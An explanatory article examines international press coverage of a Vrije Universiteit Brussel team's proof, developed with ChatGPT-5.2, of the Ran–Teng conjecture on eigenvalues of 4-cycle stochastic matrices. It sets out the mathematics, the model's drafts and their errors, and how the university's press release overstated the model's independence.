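# International press coverage of the VUB ChatGPT-5.2 proof of the Ran–Teng conjecture

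## The conjecture and the order in which the news came out

The Ran–Teng conjecture, published in 2024 by the mathematicians A. C. M. Ran and Z. E. Teng, concerns which numbers can be eigenvalues of a certain kind of 4×4 matrix of probabilities. In February 2026, five researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) in Belgium posted a paper describing how they had proved it in conversation with ChatGPT-5.2 (Thinking), a language model that OpenAI offers to ordinary subscribers. VUB issued a press release in March. Over the following months, news outlets in countries including Jordan and Poland reported that ChatGPT had solved an unproven mathematical problem, and many called it a first.

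Calling a conjecture "unproven" is accurate but adds little, because all conjectures are unproven. VUB's press release, *Chatgpt can autonomously provide mathematical proofs* (2026), correctly explains that a conjecture is a mathematical statement believed to be true because of many examples or indications, and that it becomes a theorem once someone proves it. This definition doesn't cover difficulty, since a conjecture may stay open for generations because every attempt fails, or for a couple of years because hardly anyone has tried. Looking at the mathematics helps to tell which was the case here, and requires little more than school algebra and some patience.

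### Four states in a ring

Number four states from 1 to 4 and arrange them in a ring. At every step, a process in state 1 either stays there or moves on to state 2. From 2 it stays or moves to 3, from 3 it stays or moves to 4, and from 4 it stays or returns to 1. It never steps backwards and never jumps across the ring. Write α₁ for the probability of staying in state 1, so that the probability of moving on is 1 − α₁, and do the same for the other three. The probabilities fill a square table:

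| Now in | Next in 1 | Next in 2 | Next in 3 | Next in 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α₁ | 1 − α₁ | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | α₂ | 1 − α₂ | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | α₃ | 1 − α₃ |
| 4 | 1 − α₄ | 0 | 0 | α₄ |

This is a row-stochastic matrix, meaning that it has no negative entries and each row sums to 1. Matrices with this pattern of zeros are called 4-cycle matrices. A staying probability can be 0 but must be less than 1, since a process certain to stay in one state would never get round the ring. *On the Spectral Region of n-Cycle Stochastic Matrices* (Verbeken and Ginis, 2026), a later VUB paper on rings of any length, treats the states as stages with random waiting times. A stage with staying probability α lasts 1/(1 − α) steps on average, or two steps when α is 1/2. In continuous time, the same scheme describes a chemical reaction that runs one way round a cycle.

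A number λ is an eigenvalue of a matrix if, for some column of numbers that are not all zero, multiplying by the matrix has the same effect as multiplying by λ. When all four staying probabilities are 1/2, the matrix replaces each entry in a column with the average of that entry and the next. In the column (1, i, −1, −i), where i is the square root of −1, the first entry becomes the average of 1 and i, which is ½ + ½i, or ½ + ½i times 1. The second becomes the average of i and −1, which is −½ + ½i, or ½ + ½i times i. The last two entries are also multiplied by ½ + ½i, so ½ + ½i is an eigenvalue.

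A number a + bi is nonreal when b is not 0, and it can be plotted as a point in a plane, a units across and b units up. Multiplying a point by such a number scales its distance from the origin and rotates it. Each multiplication by ½ + ½i, for example, shrinks the distance to about 71% of what it was and turns the point by 45 degrees. In the process, a nonreal eigenvalue determines how quickly a pattern in the probabilities fades and how fast it travels round the ring.

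Each 4-cycle matrix has four eigenvalues, one of which is always 1. Across all permitted values of the staying probabilities, the eigenvalues form a shape in the complex plane called the spectral region of the family. Ran and Teng asked what the nonreal part of this region looks like.

### What Ran and Teng proposed, and what VUB proved

Their answer uses the formula

G(a, b) = (b² + a² + a)² + 2a² − b².

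Verbeken, Vagenende and colleagues (2026), in *Early Evidence of Vibe-Proving with Consumer LLMs*, the preprint that started the news, quote the statement as Conjecture 20 of Ran and Teng's paper. It says that if the staying probabilities of a 4-cycle matrix all lie strictly between 0 and 1, then each nonreal eigenvalue a + bi has a > 0 and G(a, b) > 0, and lies, as it must, in the larger region already known for all 4×4 row-stochastic matrices. Ran and Teng had substantial numerical evidence for this. They had also proved that the nonreal eigenvalues of matrices with a single nonzero staying probability lie on the curve G = 0 and together cover it, so the boundary could not be tighter. They lacked a proof that no matrix in the family has a nonreal eigenvalue on the far side of the curve.

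The VUB team supplied that proof and then went further. Vagenende, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Spectral Region of 4-Cycle Stochastic Matrices*, the mathematics paper that contains the finished proof, show that a nonreal number a + bi is an eigenvalue of some 4-cycle matrix exactly when it meets three conditions:

- a ≥ 0
- a + |b| ≤ 1
- G(a, b) ≥ 0

Here |b| is b without its sign. Nonreal eigenvalues come in pairs a + bi and a − bi, so the lower half of the region is a reflection of the upper half. The real eigenvalues fill the interval from −1 to 1.

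The word "exactly" adds a converse to Conjecture 20, which in the preprint's wording is only that the eigenvalues lie in the region. The converse is that every point of the region is an eigenvalue of some matrix in the family. The mathematics paper, however, attributes a description of the whole region to Ran and Teng, so the two VUB papers differ slightly on how much of the theorem was conjectured. The change from strict to non-strict inequalities is harmless, because by the equality case in the VUB proof, an eigenvalue can lie on the curve G = 0 only if three of the staying probabilities are 0, and the conjecture as quoted excludes those matrices.

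### Three points to try

The first two conditions define a triangle with corners at i, −i and 1. The third removes a region from each half of the triangle, along its vertical side. In the upper half, this region lies between the vertical axis and a curve that runs from i down to 0, bulging to the right but never past a = 1/6.

When all four staying probabilities are 1/2, the matrix has nonreal eigenvalues ½ ± ½i. Since ½ + ½ = 1, they lie on the slanting right-hand edges of the triangle, as far out as the second condition permits. G is 1.25 there, well above zero.

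Next, keep one staying probability at 1/2 and set the other three to 0. The process hesitates in one state and marches through the rest. Its eigenvalues are the solutions of

λ³(λ − ½) = ½,

which are 1, a negative number near −0.74, and a pair close to 0.12 ± 0.81i. Put the unrounded pair into G and the result is 0. These points lie on the curve, and this is one of the matrices that Ran and Teng had already used to show that the curve belongs to the region.

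The point 0.5i is more interesting because it easily passes the first two conditions, with a = 0 and |b| = 0.5, but is still excluded. G(0, 0.5) = 0.25² − 0.25 = −0.1875, so no 4-cycle matrix has 0.5i as an eigenvalue, whatever the staying probabilities. A pattern with this eigenvalue would make an exact quarter-turn at each step while losing half its strength. On this ring, waiting makes the pattern fade but also slows the turn. An exact quarter-turn therefore requires a process that never waits, which has eigenvalue i and keeps the pattern at full strength.

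If the rules are relaxed, 0.5i can be an eigenvalue. For example, a process can move on with probability 5/8 and stay, step back or jump across the ring with probability 1/8 each. Its matrix multiplies every entry of the column (1, i, −1, −i) by 0.5i. This matrix is an average of two others, one that always moves on and one whose rows are all identical. Verbeken and Ginis (2026), in *The Eigenvalue Region of a Family of Markov Chains*, another VUB follow-up, mention this kind of averaging as a known way to pull an eigenvalue straight towards 0. It doesn't work for the 4-cycle family because it allows the moves that the family rules out. The conjecture was about this difference between ordinary 4×4 row-stochastic matrices, which can have 0.5i as an eigenvalue, and 4-cycle matrices, which cannot.

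### Where the edges come from

The argument behind the theorem is short enough to sketch. For this family, λ is a nonreal eigenvalue exactly when

(λ − α₁)(λ − α₂)(λ − α₃)(λ − α₄) = (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)(1 − α₃)(1 − α₄).

The right-hand side is a positive real number. Suppose λ lies above the horizontal axis, with an arrow drawn to it from each of the four α, which lie on the axis between 0 and 1. Multiplying complex numbers adds their angles, so the four arrows' angles must add up to a whole number of turns. Each angle is between 0 and 180 degrees, so the total must be 360 and the average 90. An arrow from 0 to λ has an angle no larger than any of these four, so its angle is at most 90 degrees. So λ cannot lie to the left of the vertical axis, which proves a ≥ 0.

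The other two conditions come from the lengths of the arrows. If each arrow's length is divided by the matching 1 − α, the logarithms of the four results must sum to 0 for an eigenvalue. As a function of the angle, this logarithm is strictly convex, meaning that its graph curves upward throughout. With the total angle fixed, the sum is therefore smallest when the four angles are equal and largest when they are as unequal as the limits permit. For an eigenvalue, the smallest sum must be at most 0 and the largest at least 0. When the angles are equal, each is 90 degrees and the four staying probabilities are equal, and the first condition becomes a + b ≤ 1. At the unequal extreme, three arrows start from 0 and the fourth takes up the remaining angle, and after much algebra the second condition becomes G ≥ 0. Sometimes the sum has no upper limit, but then G is positive anyway. The first two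 worked points are examples of these two extremes.

For the converse, the VUB authors take a weighted average of a given 4-cycle matrix and the identity matrix. The result is still a 4-cycle matrix, but its eigenvalue moves in a straight line towards 1. Every point inside the region lies on such a line from the curve G = 0 to the point 1, so every point is an eigenvalue of some 4-cycle matrix.

None of these tools was new in 2026. The preprint traces the approach to a 1946 paper by Dmitriev and Dynkin.

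### A narrow question in an old subject

That paper continues a line of work that began when the Russian mathematician Kolmogorov asked which complex numbers can be eigenvalues of an n×n row-stochastic matrix, with no restriction on where its zeros are. As Verbeken and colleagues recount, Dmitriev and Dynkin answered this for sizes 2 to 5, and in 1951 Karpelevich answered it for every size, with a proof reputed to be very hard to read. The survey *The NIEP* states that the resulting regions are star-shaped around 0, meaning that if a point is in the region, so is the whole segment from it to 0. Since i is an eigenvalue of some 4×4 row-stochastic matrix, this is a second way to see that 0.5i must be too.

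The answer for 4×4 row-stochastic matrices in general has therefore been known for about eighty years. The question reopens when particular entries must be zero, because the general region is then too large and no general theorem gives the smaller one. Steve Kirkland found the smaller region for stochastic Leslie matrices, a type familiar from models of populations divided by age. Verbeken and Ginis point out in their paper on rings of any length that the matrices that trace the curve G = 0 belong to this type once the states are renumbered. In *The nonnegative inverse eigenvalue problem with prescribed zero patterns in dimension three* (2024), Ran and Teng settled every possible pattern for 3×3 matrices. Their abstract mentions only "some remarks" on dimension four, but those remarks include two conjectures, one of which is the 4-cycle statement.

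The title of their paper contains the name of a well-known hard problem, the nonnegative inverse eigenvalue problem, which a reader could easily confuse with the conjecture. The problem is to determine which lists of n numbers can be all the eigenvalues of one n×n matrix with no negative entries. In the abstract of *The NIEP* (2017), a survey with 130 references, Johnson, Marijuán and colleagues wonder whether it is the hardest problem in matrix analysis. According to *The Nonnegative Inverse Eigenvalue Problem* (2026), a doctoral dissertation at Washington State University, it has been solved up to size 4 and remains open from size 5. The Ran–Teng conjecture concerns single eigenvalues of 4×4 matrices with one pattern of zeros, so proving it does not settle any of the larger problem's open cases.

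Few people were working on the Ran–Teng conjecture. The mathematics paper lists four references: Karpelevich, Dmitriev and Dynkin, Ran and Teng, and the team's own preprint. Neither VUB paper cites an earlier attempt on the conjecture. Three of the VUB team, Vagenende, Verbeken and Guerry, already specialised in the area and had written in 2025 about the eigenvalue regions of another restricted class of stochastic matrices. By September 2026 Verbeken and Ginis had determined the region for rings of every length from three upwards, developing the same angle-and-convexity argument. The theorem is a real result on a question that had been open for about two years, but the subject has a small readership, and nothing suggests that many mathematicians had tried and failed to prove the conjecture.

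### The dates

The preprint is dated 21 February 2026. ZDNet Korea reported on it before the end of that month, so its report cannot have come from VUB's press release, which was issued on 16 March. The preprint mainly describes how the authors and the model worked. The authors included four successive drafts of the proof in an appendix and promised that the full proof would soon follow. The mathematics paper appeared on 7 May, seven weeks after the press release. Until then, a journalist who wanted to show the proof to an outside mathematician had only the appendix to send.

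The exact date of the article in SciTechDaily, an American science news site, is uncertain. The date in its reference line, 21 February 2026, is the preprint's. The article repeats, word for word, the remarks by Verbeken, Ginis and Algaba in the press release, so it appeared on or after 16 March. Roya News' *ChatGPT Solves Previously Unproven Geometry Problem* (2026), from Jordan, is dated 31 March, and The Mainstream's *ChatGPT generates original proof for unproven Geometry problem in breakthrough study*, from India, also calls the conjecture a geometry problem. The word "geometry" does not occur in VUB's release, so these outlets probably drew on some report in between. If that report was SciTechDaily's, it came out in the second half of March.

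| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Ran and Teng publish the conjecture in the *Electronic Journal of Linear Algebra* |
| 21 February 2026 | The VUB team posts the preprint |
| Late February 2026 | ZDNet Korea reports the result |
| 16 March 2026 | VUB issues the press release |
| 16 March 2026 or later, probably by the end of the month | SciTechDaily publishes its article |
| 31 March 2026 | Roya News reports a solved "geometry problem" |
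| March to July 2026 | Outlets in Turkey, Russia, the Czech Republic, Poland, Spain and elsewhere carry the story |
| 7 May 2026 | The VUB team posts the mathematics paper with the finished proof |

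## What the research paper says about who did the work

For the first weeks of the coverage, the preprint was the only source on how the proof came about. According to the preprint, the researchers chose the problem, wrote down the theorem they hoped to prove and named a method to try. ChatGPT worked out how to apply the method to 4-cycle matrices, which gave a plausible argument with gaps. Closing the gaps took longer than finding the argument. In their abstract, Verbeken and colleagues call the model "most useful for high-level proof search" and human experts "essential for correctness-critical closure".

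### A record with a gap at the start

The work began informally in ChatGPT-5.1 (Thinking), and the team did not keep those chats. For the preprint, they ran the opening prompts again in ChatGPT-5.2 (Thinking) and shared the new conversations. Verbeken and colleagues list seven transcripts, the first two of which are these reruns, and print four drafts of the proof, labelled A to D.

| Transcript | Contents, according to the authors' list | Draft |
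|---|---|---|
| 1 (rerun) | Opening prompt and plan of the proof, then checks of the algebra with ChatGPT's Python tool | |
| 2 (rerun) | "Hypercritical" review, which finds a gap in the use of Karamata's inequality | |
| 3 | Review of the first full attempt, with a list of gaps | A |
| 4 | First essentially complete draft | C |
| 5 | Review of Lemma 4 and check of a key factorization | |
| 6 | Separate review in a fresh session, which confirms some of the faults | |
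| 7 | Rewrite in a strict step-by-step format | D |

This list does not include the session that produced draft A. Transcript 3 starts with draft A already written, and Transcript 1, which contains the plan, is a later re-enactment. The re-enactment shows that ChatGPT-5.2 can produce the plan from the team's opening prompt, but it is weaker evidence of the original discovery, because by then the authors knew which plan had worked and were using a newer model. The lost chats may have contained false starts or important hints. Readers can check the authors' account against the conversations from Transcript 3 onwards.

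According to the preprint's statement of author contributions, Brecht Verbeken "co-constructed the proof" with the two versions of the model. Verbeken, Brando Vagenende and Marie-Anne Guerry reviewed and validated the final version, and Verbeken wrote the first draft of the preprint with Andres Algaba. All three named reviewers were therefore members of the team, and Verbeken was checking work he had helped produce.

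### What the researchers brought to the first prompt

A good part of the problem was in place before any chat began, because Ran and Teng had supplied the exact formula for the boundary, G(a, b) = 0. The VUB researchers wrote this formula into a target theorem and gave the theorem to the model. Proving that no eigenvalue lies beyond a given curve is usually easier than finding the curve, because the prover knows what a messy inequality derived along the way should turn into.

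They also pointed the model to Dmitriev and Dynkin's 1946 method of working with angles and convex functions.

Verbeken and colleagues openly acknowledge this help. They list four limitations of their study, and under scope they write that the problem came with "strong prior scaffolding", meaning the conjectured boundary and the trigonometric method. They did not test the model on a problem without such scaffolding. They advise others who want to try vibe-proving to choose problems that have it, with a theorem that can be stated exactly and a known type of argument that looks likely to fit. That is sensible advice for getting a proof, but the scaffolding means that the case offers little support for the press release's claim that ChatGPT worked independently.

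### The plan that ChatGPT proposed

The plan is the argument about four arrows from the staying probabilities α to a candidate eigenvalue λ above the horizontal axis. The arrows' angles add up to 360 degrees (2π in the drafts). Each arrow has a ratio, which is its length divided by the matching 1 − α. For λ to be an eigenvalue, the four ratios must multiply to 1.

Let F(u) be the logarithm of the ratio for an arrow at angle u. Then the four values of F must add to 0. Draft A shows that F is strictly convex by computing its second derivative, which is always positive. Two classical inequalities then give the smallest and largest possible sum.

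By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function's values at several points is at least its value at the average point. For example, the squares of 1 and 3 average 5, while the square of their average is 4. Here the four angles average 90°, so the sum of F at those angles is at least four times F(90°). For λ = a + bi, F(90°) is the logarithm of b/(1 − a), so the smallest possible product of the ratios is the fourth power of b/(1 − a). If that exceeds 1, no choice of staying probabilities works, which proves the condition a + b ≤ 1.

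Karamata's inequality gives the largest sum, where there is one. It compares two lists of numbers with the same total, each sorted from largest to smallest. If the running totals of one list never fall below those of the other, the first list majorizes the second, and any convex function has at least as large a sum over the first. For example, the lists 120, 80, 80, 80 and 100, 95, 85, 80 both add up to 360. The running totals are 120, 200 and 280 for the first list and 100, 195 and 280 for the second, so the first has the larger sum of F. If no angle may be below 80 degrees, the most uneven list of four angles with this total is one 120 and three 80s.

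In the proof, each angle is at least m, the angle of an arrow from 0 to λ. The most uneven choice is three angles of m and one of 360° − 3m, which makes three of the staying probabilities 0.

The four angles can approach but never reach M, the angle of an arrow from 1 to λ, because a staying probability must be less than 1. If 360° − 3m is below M, the uneven choice is allowed and gives the largest product. This is the "tight regime" in the drafts. Otherwise one staying probability can approach 1, and the product grows without limit because that probability's ratio has 1 − α in the denominator.

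The conjectured curve comes in at the next step. In the tight regime, the formulas for the sine and cosine of a tripled angle turn the largest product into |λ|⁶/N, where |λ| is the distance of λ from 0 and

N = 4a³ − 3a² − 4ab² + b².

An eigenvalue in this regime therefore needs |λ|⁶ ≥ N, an inequality that looks nothing like the conjecture. To connect them, write r for |λ|², which is a² + b², and c for 1 − 2a. Some rearranging gives

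|λ − 1|² = r + c and G = r² − cr + 4a².

Multiply the two. The terms in r² cancel, and what remains is

|λ − 1|² · G = r³ + (4a² − c²)r + 4a²c = |λ|⁶ − N.

|λ − 1|² is the squared distance from λ to 1, so it is positive for every nonreal λ. The difference |λ|⁶ − N therefore has the same sign as G, so the inequality from the 1946 method is the same condition as Ran and Teng's G ≥ 0. Draft A already contains this identity, with the remark that it follows by "direct expansion and factorization". Verbeken and colleagues record a separate check of it in Transcript 5, and draft D includes the full expansion.

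Four points show how the test works in practice:

| λ | Smallest product | Largest product | Eigenvalue of a 4-cycle matrix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ + ½i | 1 | no limit | yes |
| 0.1 + 0.88i | 0.914 | 1.100 | yes |
| 0.1 + 0.6i | 0.198 | 0.267 | no |
| 0.5i | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | no |

At 0.5i the lower limit m is 90 degrees, so all four angles have to be 90 and only one product is possible. At 0.1 + 0.88i the product can be slightly below or above 1, depending on the angles. If the angles change gradually from one arrangement to the other, the product must pass through 1, so this point is an eigenvalue. All four drafts prove the converse half of the theorem this way.

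How much credit the model deserves for the plan depends on how one values adaptation. Vagenende and colleagues write of Dmitriev and Dynkin's method that "the same pattern underlies our proof". They list novelty first among the preprint's four limitations, explaining that the strategy stayed within a classical template and that the model's main contribution was to assemble that template and fit it to 4-cycle matrices. The fitting took some work, since the tight regime and the factorization are specific to this family. But the central idea, to replace matrix entries with angles and then use convexity, was eighty years old, and the researchers had given it to the model.

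### Generate, referee, repair

Verbeken and colleagues describe their workflow as a loop. The model generates all or part of a proof, then checks it for faults, often in a new session. A researcher turns the objections into specific tasks, such as checking that a quantity is positive before squaring it, and the model proposes repairs. The researchers advise running several sessions in parallel to get competing repairs, and adopting only those that a person can verify. They also advise keeping numbered versions and rechecking later steps after every change, because a repair in one place can break something elsewhere.

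The errors the paper reports are mostly technical. Under error modes, one of its four limitations, it lists mistakes about which quadrant an angle lies in, missing sign checks before squaring, and algebra so compressed that necessary steps were absent. The sign checks matter because squaring preserves an inequality between positive numbers but can reverse it when one is negative. For example, −3 is less than 2, but 9 is greater than 4. Draft A squares both sides of an inequality without mentioning their signs, while Draft D first checks that the left-hand side is positive.

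Draft A's proof of Lemma 2, which covers the case in which the product has no upper limit, contains a false claim. The proof lets one angle u rise towards M and sets the other three to (360° − u)/3. The error is the claim that each of the three is then at most (360° − M)/3. Each is larger than that, because u is smaller than M. For λ = ½ + ½i, where M is 135°, taking u = 130° makes the other three about 76.7°, which is above the claimed limit of 75°. The lemma still holds because the three angles only need to stay between m and M. Two separate reviews, in Transcripts 3 and 6, picked out this lemma.

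Verbeken and colleagues present draft B as the version that documents the repair, but the printed draft B still contains the false sentence and is nearly identical to draft A apart from notation and cross-references. The repair first appears in draft C.

In the Karamata step, Drafts A and B state without proof that the uneven list of angles majorizes every other permitted list. Karamata's inequality requires this condition, so it needs a proof. Draft D proves it by checking the running totals in turn. Each check takes one line because every angle is at least m.

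Lemma 4 took the most work. It has to show that every point on or beyond the curve, where G ≤ 0, falls in the tight regime. Otherwise the case without an upper limit might let in eigenvalues on the wrong side of the curve. The proof treats G as a quadratic in b², which gives the smallest value that b² can have for a given a, and then shows that this value is large enough to make N positive. At the end it compares two expressions by squaring them. Both squares begin

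1 − 12a + 36a² + 32a³ − 192a⁴,

and one has an extra term, 256a⁶, which settles the matter. Draft A gives the 256a⁶ in passing. In draft C, which is longer and more careful in other places, the comparison shrinks to a remark that "algebraic expansion shows" the result. Only draft D carries it out in full. According to Verbeken and colleagues, obligations of this sort were the slowest part of the project, slower than producing candidate arguments. They list this verification bottleneck as a limitation too, and recommend handing such expansions to computer algebra software.

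Draft D came out of Transcript 7, in which the model rewrote the proof in a format advocated by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, setting out each step separately to show what it depends on. Instead of working out the second derivative of F, the model wrote that the result was a direct computation "as in the user's draft", a phrase left over from the chat. Draft C does contain that computation, line by line, but the authors' list links draft C to Transcript 4, another ChatGPT session. The model had apparently credited the researcher with text that came at least partly from a conversation with ChatGPT. By this stage, the two contributions probably can't be separated sentence by sentence.

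### Slips that got through

Several small mistakes remained after the reviews. In draft D, the new proof of Lemma 2 includes the claim that (360° − m)/3 is less than M because M is more than 90° and m is positive. That does not follow, since if m is 10° and M is 100°, then (360° − m)/3 is about 117°. The claim does hold wherever a + b ≤ 1, which covers every point that matters, and the mathematics paper leaves it out.

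Two other slips remain in the finished paper. One is a quadrant error, a type that Vagenende and colleagues had warned about. They write the angle of an arrow as the arctangent of its height divided by its horizontal distance. The usual arctangent gives the wrong angle for an arrow that points up and to the left. The arrow from ¾ to ½ + ½i has an angle of about 117 degrees, but the formula gives −63. Drafts A and B avoid the problem by using the cotangent. The arctangent formula first appears in draft C and is still there in draft D and in May. The paper still correctly concludes that the angle falls steadily as the starting point of the arrow moves left.

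The other slip is in the proof of Lemma 4, where draft D and the mathematics paper both state that G can be zero or negative only if a is strictly less than 1/6. But G is also 0 when a = 1/6 and b² = 11/36, where the curve reaches furthest right. The lemma still holds there, and the theorem only has to exclude points where G is negative, so nothing else changes.

None of this puts the theorem in doubt. Human readers repair such things without noticing, which is perhaps why they are still there. A proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, would have rejected them. Verbeken and colleagues discuss three such programs, Lean, Coq and Isabelle, and acknowledge that they give a guarantee a language model cannot. They did not attempt a computer-checked version, which would have meant encoding the trigonometry, the convexity arguments and the long inequalities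 in a form the program accepts. They considered that beyond the scope of a case study. They describe their version as "a conventional, human-checked proof accompanied by an auditable chat trail".

### How far one case goes

This one success shows that someone who knows the field can settle an open question with an ordinary ChatGPT subscription and get much of the argument from the model. The account of where the effort went is also believable, because the errors the authors report are visible in the drafts they printed, and authors trying to flatter the model would be unlikely to dwell on them.

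The preprint cannot show how often the method works, because it covers only one problem, and a team is more likely to write up a session that produced a theorem than one that didn't. It also doesn't compare the work with an attempt made without ChatGPT. Verbeken, Vagenende and Guerry had already published on eigenvalue regions, and with the 1946 paper in hand they might have proved the conjecture on their own, though perhaps more slowly. The record is thinnest on the question of most interest to newspapers, whether the model had the idea, because the first chats are missing and the method was in the prompt. The preprint's title fairly describes the work as "early evidence" and a "case study".

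When two refereeing sessions find the same fault, that is weaker evidence than when two mathematicians do, because both sessions run on the same model and may miss the same things. The arctangent formula remained after a rewrite by the model and a review by three specialists.

### From the preprint to the finished proof

In May the team published the theorem separately, in an ordinary mathematics paper. Near the start, Vagenende and colleagues say they developed the proof with "partial assistance from a large language model". They refer readers to the preprint for the process, and add that they mention it "only as a disclosure". The name ChatGPT appears only in the reference list, in the preprint's title. Vincent Ginis, the fifth author of the preprint, is not an author of the May paper.

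The finished proof keeps the model's plan for showing that no eigenvalue lies outside the region, but it proves the converse differently. The drafts argued that the product of the ratios must pass through 1 somewhere, which shows that a suitable matrix exists without identifying it, even though drafts C and D call the argument constructive. Vagenende and colleagues instead average a known matrix with the identity matrix, a shorter argument that gives the matrix explicitly. The paper doesn't record whether a person or the model thought of it. Its outline of the proof still describes the old argument, so the change probably came late.

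A later VUB paper uses the same kind of argument to cover rings of any length. For these rings, the boundary of the nonreal part of the spectral region alternates between straight segments, which come from matrices with equal staying probabilities, and curved arcs, which come from matrices with a single nonzero staying probability. In the four-state case, the upper half has one segment and one arc. Every nonreal point of the region is an eigenvalue of a matrix with at most two different staying probabilities. The real eigenvalues fill the interval from −1 to 1 when the number of states is even, but only the numbers above 0 and up to 1 when it is odd.

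The general result also shows how fast the individual steps in a chemical cycle must be to produce a given rhythm. If a pattern in a one-way cycle of three stages fades at rate 1 and oscillates with angular frequency ½, at least one stage must have an exit rate of 5/6 or more. If the reactions can also run backwards, 2/3 is enough.

The general theorem includes the ring of four, so it amounts to a second proof of the Ran–Teng conjecture. It is hardly an independent one, since Verbeken is an author of both papers and the later paper acknowledges drawing heavily on the four-state case. Its declaration on AI is more specific than the one in the mathematics paper. The authors used ChatGPT 5.5 to help organise and present the proof, typeset it and write code for the plots, and ChatGPT 6 Astra for rewriting. They do not credit either model with finding the argument.

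Neither paper on the four-state ring appears to have been published in a journal. The later paper's reference list still cites the mathematics paper as a preprint, but it gives a 2026 volume and page numbers in the *Electronic Journal of Linear Algebra* for another article by Vagenende, Verbeken and Guerry, on a different class of stochastic matrices. Ran and Teng had published their conjecture in the same journal.

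## What the university's press release claimed

On 16 March 2026, VUB issued a press release titled "Chatgpt can autonomously provide mathematical proofs". The subtitle, however, said that the "VUB Data Analytics Lab" had solved the conjecture "with commercial language model", which makes ChatGPT the lab's tool. A headline based on the title would therefore give readers a different idea of what had happened than one based on the subtitle. Seven weeks later, in May, the team wrote of "partial assistance" from a language model, a much smaller claim for ChatGPT than the university had made.

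In the title, VUB also presents a single proof as a general ability. It is more careful in the opening sentence, writing that "it is possible to develop original mathematical proofs using commercial language models". One proof is enough to show that this is possible, and the wording does not specify who develops the proofs.

### Claim by claim

The table sets the main claims in the release beside the preprint by Verbeken and colleagues.

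| Press release | Preprint | Does the preprint support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT can provide proofs "autonomously" | The authors use "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" only for other systems | No |
| ChatGPT "could independently solve a mathematical problem" | ChatGPT proposed the plan early, but the researchers gave it the theorem and the method | Only with heavy qualification |
| ChatGPT "largely developed the structure" of the proof | The model was "strongest at proposing global structure" | Yes |
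| It did so "with minimal human intervention" | The researchers chose the target, steered the sessions and spent most of their time on checking and repair | Not for the proof as a whole |
| The lab is "one of the first" to show this | The authors offer "early evidence" and do not rank themselves | The sentence is missing, though "early" comes close |
| People "are still crucial" for verification | Human experts "remain essential for correctness-critical closure" | Yes |

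"Autonomously" is the hardest word to defend. Verbeken and colleagues present their work as a complement to semi-autonomous systems that others had already applied to open problems on a large scale. They asked what a researcher with an ordinary subscription could do. They define vibe-proving as theorem development "through conversational interaction rather than one-shot outputs", which is close to the opposite of leaving the model to work alone.

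The same day, the science news site Phys.org published a version of the release with a milder headline, *ChatGPT can provide original mathematical proofs, researchers show* (2026). Its named author is Frans Steenhoudt, VUB's press contact for science and research. The headline has "original" where the release has "autonomously". "Original" is the better word because nobody is known to have proved the conjecture before.

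In VUB's sentence, "minimal human intervention" refers to the structure of the proof. That is arguably accurate, since the model worked out its plan in response to a few prompts. But most readers will apply the phrase to the whole proof, and for that it is wrong. At the most difficult point, the researchers appear to have written the proof themselves and used the model to check it. To finish Lemma 4, the step that took the most work, Verbeken and colleagues report that they "wrote a fully expanded Lamport-style draft" and then asked ChatGPT to look for sign errors.

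VUB attributes the sentence containing "one of the first" to "the short description", but the preprint's abstract contains nothing like it. Perhaps the lab sent the press office its own summary. The phrase is a reasonable ranking because "one of" allows for earlier results. The Rényi Institute (2026), a mathematics institute in Budapest, had reported in January that ChatGPT-5.2 had solved several problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. SciTechDaily's headline used "for the first time", which excludes those results.

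The release's title describes the model as solving the problem independently, but the main correction is in the text. In the third paragraph, VUB writes that human experts were "essential for correctness checking", which is nearly the wording of the preprint's abstract, and it returns to the point near the end. VUB never explains how a model can solve a problem independently when experts are essential to the solution, so reporters had to choose between the two descriptions.

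### What the release left out

VUB spends most of a paragraph explaining what a conjecture is but never states the Ran–Teng conjecture. The words "matrix", "eigenvalue" and "probability" do not appear. The only hint of the subject is the phrase "Spectral Region Characterisation" in the preprint's title, which few journalists could have understood. A sentence about a process that moves one way round a ring of four states would have helped. Without it, reporters could say that the problem was unproven, but could not tell readers whether it was famous or obscure, or which branch of mathematics it belonged to.

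VUB's press release also doesn't mention that the researchers gave the model a precise theorem to prove and pointed it to a method from 1946. This omission matters more than any single adverb, because readers who knew about these hints could have judged for themselves whether "independently" was accurate.

According to the release, seven chat sessions and four versions "collectively produced the final proof". VUB doesn't mention that two of those sessions are reruns of lost chats. It calls human verification crucial but doesn't name Brando Vagenende or Marie-Anne Guerry, who validated the final proof with Brecht Verbeken. It quotes Verbeken, Vincent Ginis and Andres Algaba, but not Ran, Teng or any other mathematician from outside the team.

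Some of the odd wording probably comes from translation. VUB writes "structure of the evidence" where it must mean "structure of the proof", and says that a proven conjecture becomes a "theorem (theorem)". The Dutch word *bewijs* means both "proof" and "evidence", so VUB may well have written the text in Dutch first. The copy on VUB's own news site has the same errors.

If the release was first written in Dutch, "autonomously" and "independently" may both translate *zelfstandig*. Dutch schools use that word for pupils who work through an assignment by themselves, whoever set it. That sense would describe what ChatGPT did more fairly. This is a guess, because no Dutch version of the release has turned up. No Belgian press report has turned up either, nor has a later interview in which the authors explain or qualify these words.

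### How far "independently" holds

There are good reasons to use the word. The team used a product that anyone could subscribe to, without a specialised theorem-proving system. ChatGPT proposed its plan early on, and most of it remained in the final proof. The model also did much of the work of turning a 1946 method that might work into an argument that fits 4-cycle matrices.

Verbeken and colleagues give the model even more credit in one sentence of the preprint's discussion, where they write that it "supplied a viable global architecture early" and add in brackets that this included the "characterization theorem". But elsewhere in the preprint they write that they "provided a target theorem statement", and they list specifying the theorem as a human contribution. The word "independently" would be much easier to accept if ChatGPT had formulated the theorem as well as the plan.

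The researchers' chronology may explain the discrepancy. They had noticed that 4-cycle matrices already reach the right-hand boundary of the region for all 4×4 row-stochastic matrices. Together with Ran and Teng's curve on the left, this suggested a description of the whole region, which goes beyond the conjecture. They gave ChatGPT Ran and Teng's paper and explained this observation, and "this resulted in" the theorem. The theorem's exact wording may therefore have come from a conversation with ChatGPT, possibly one of the lost ones, although the observation behind it was the researchers' own.

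The release also oversimplifies who found the mistakes. ChatGPT's own reviews exposed several of the gaps, but the researchers asked for those reviews and decided which objections and repairs to accept. A model working independently would have had to do both itself.

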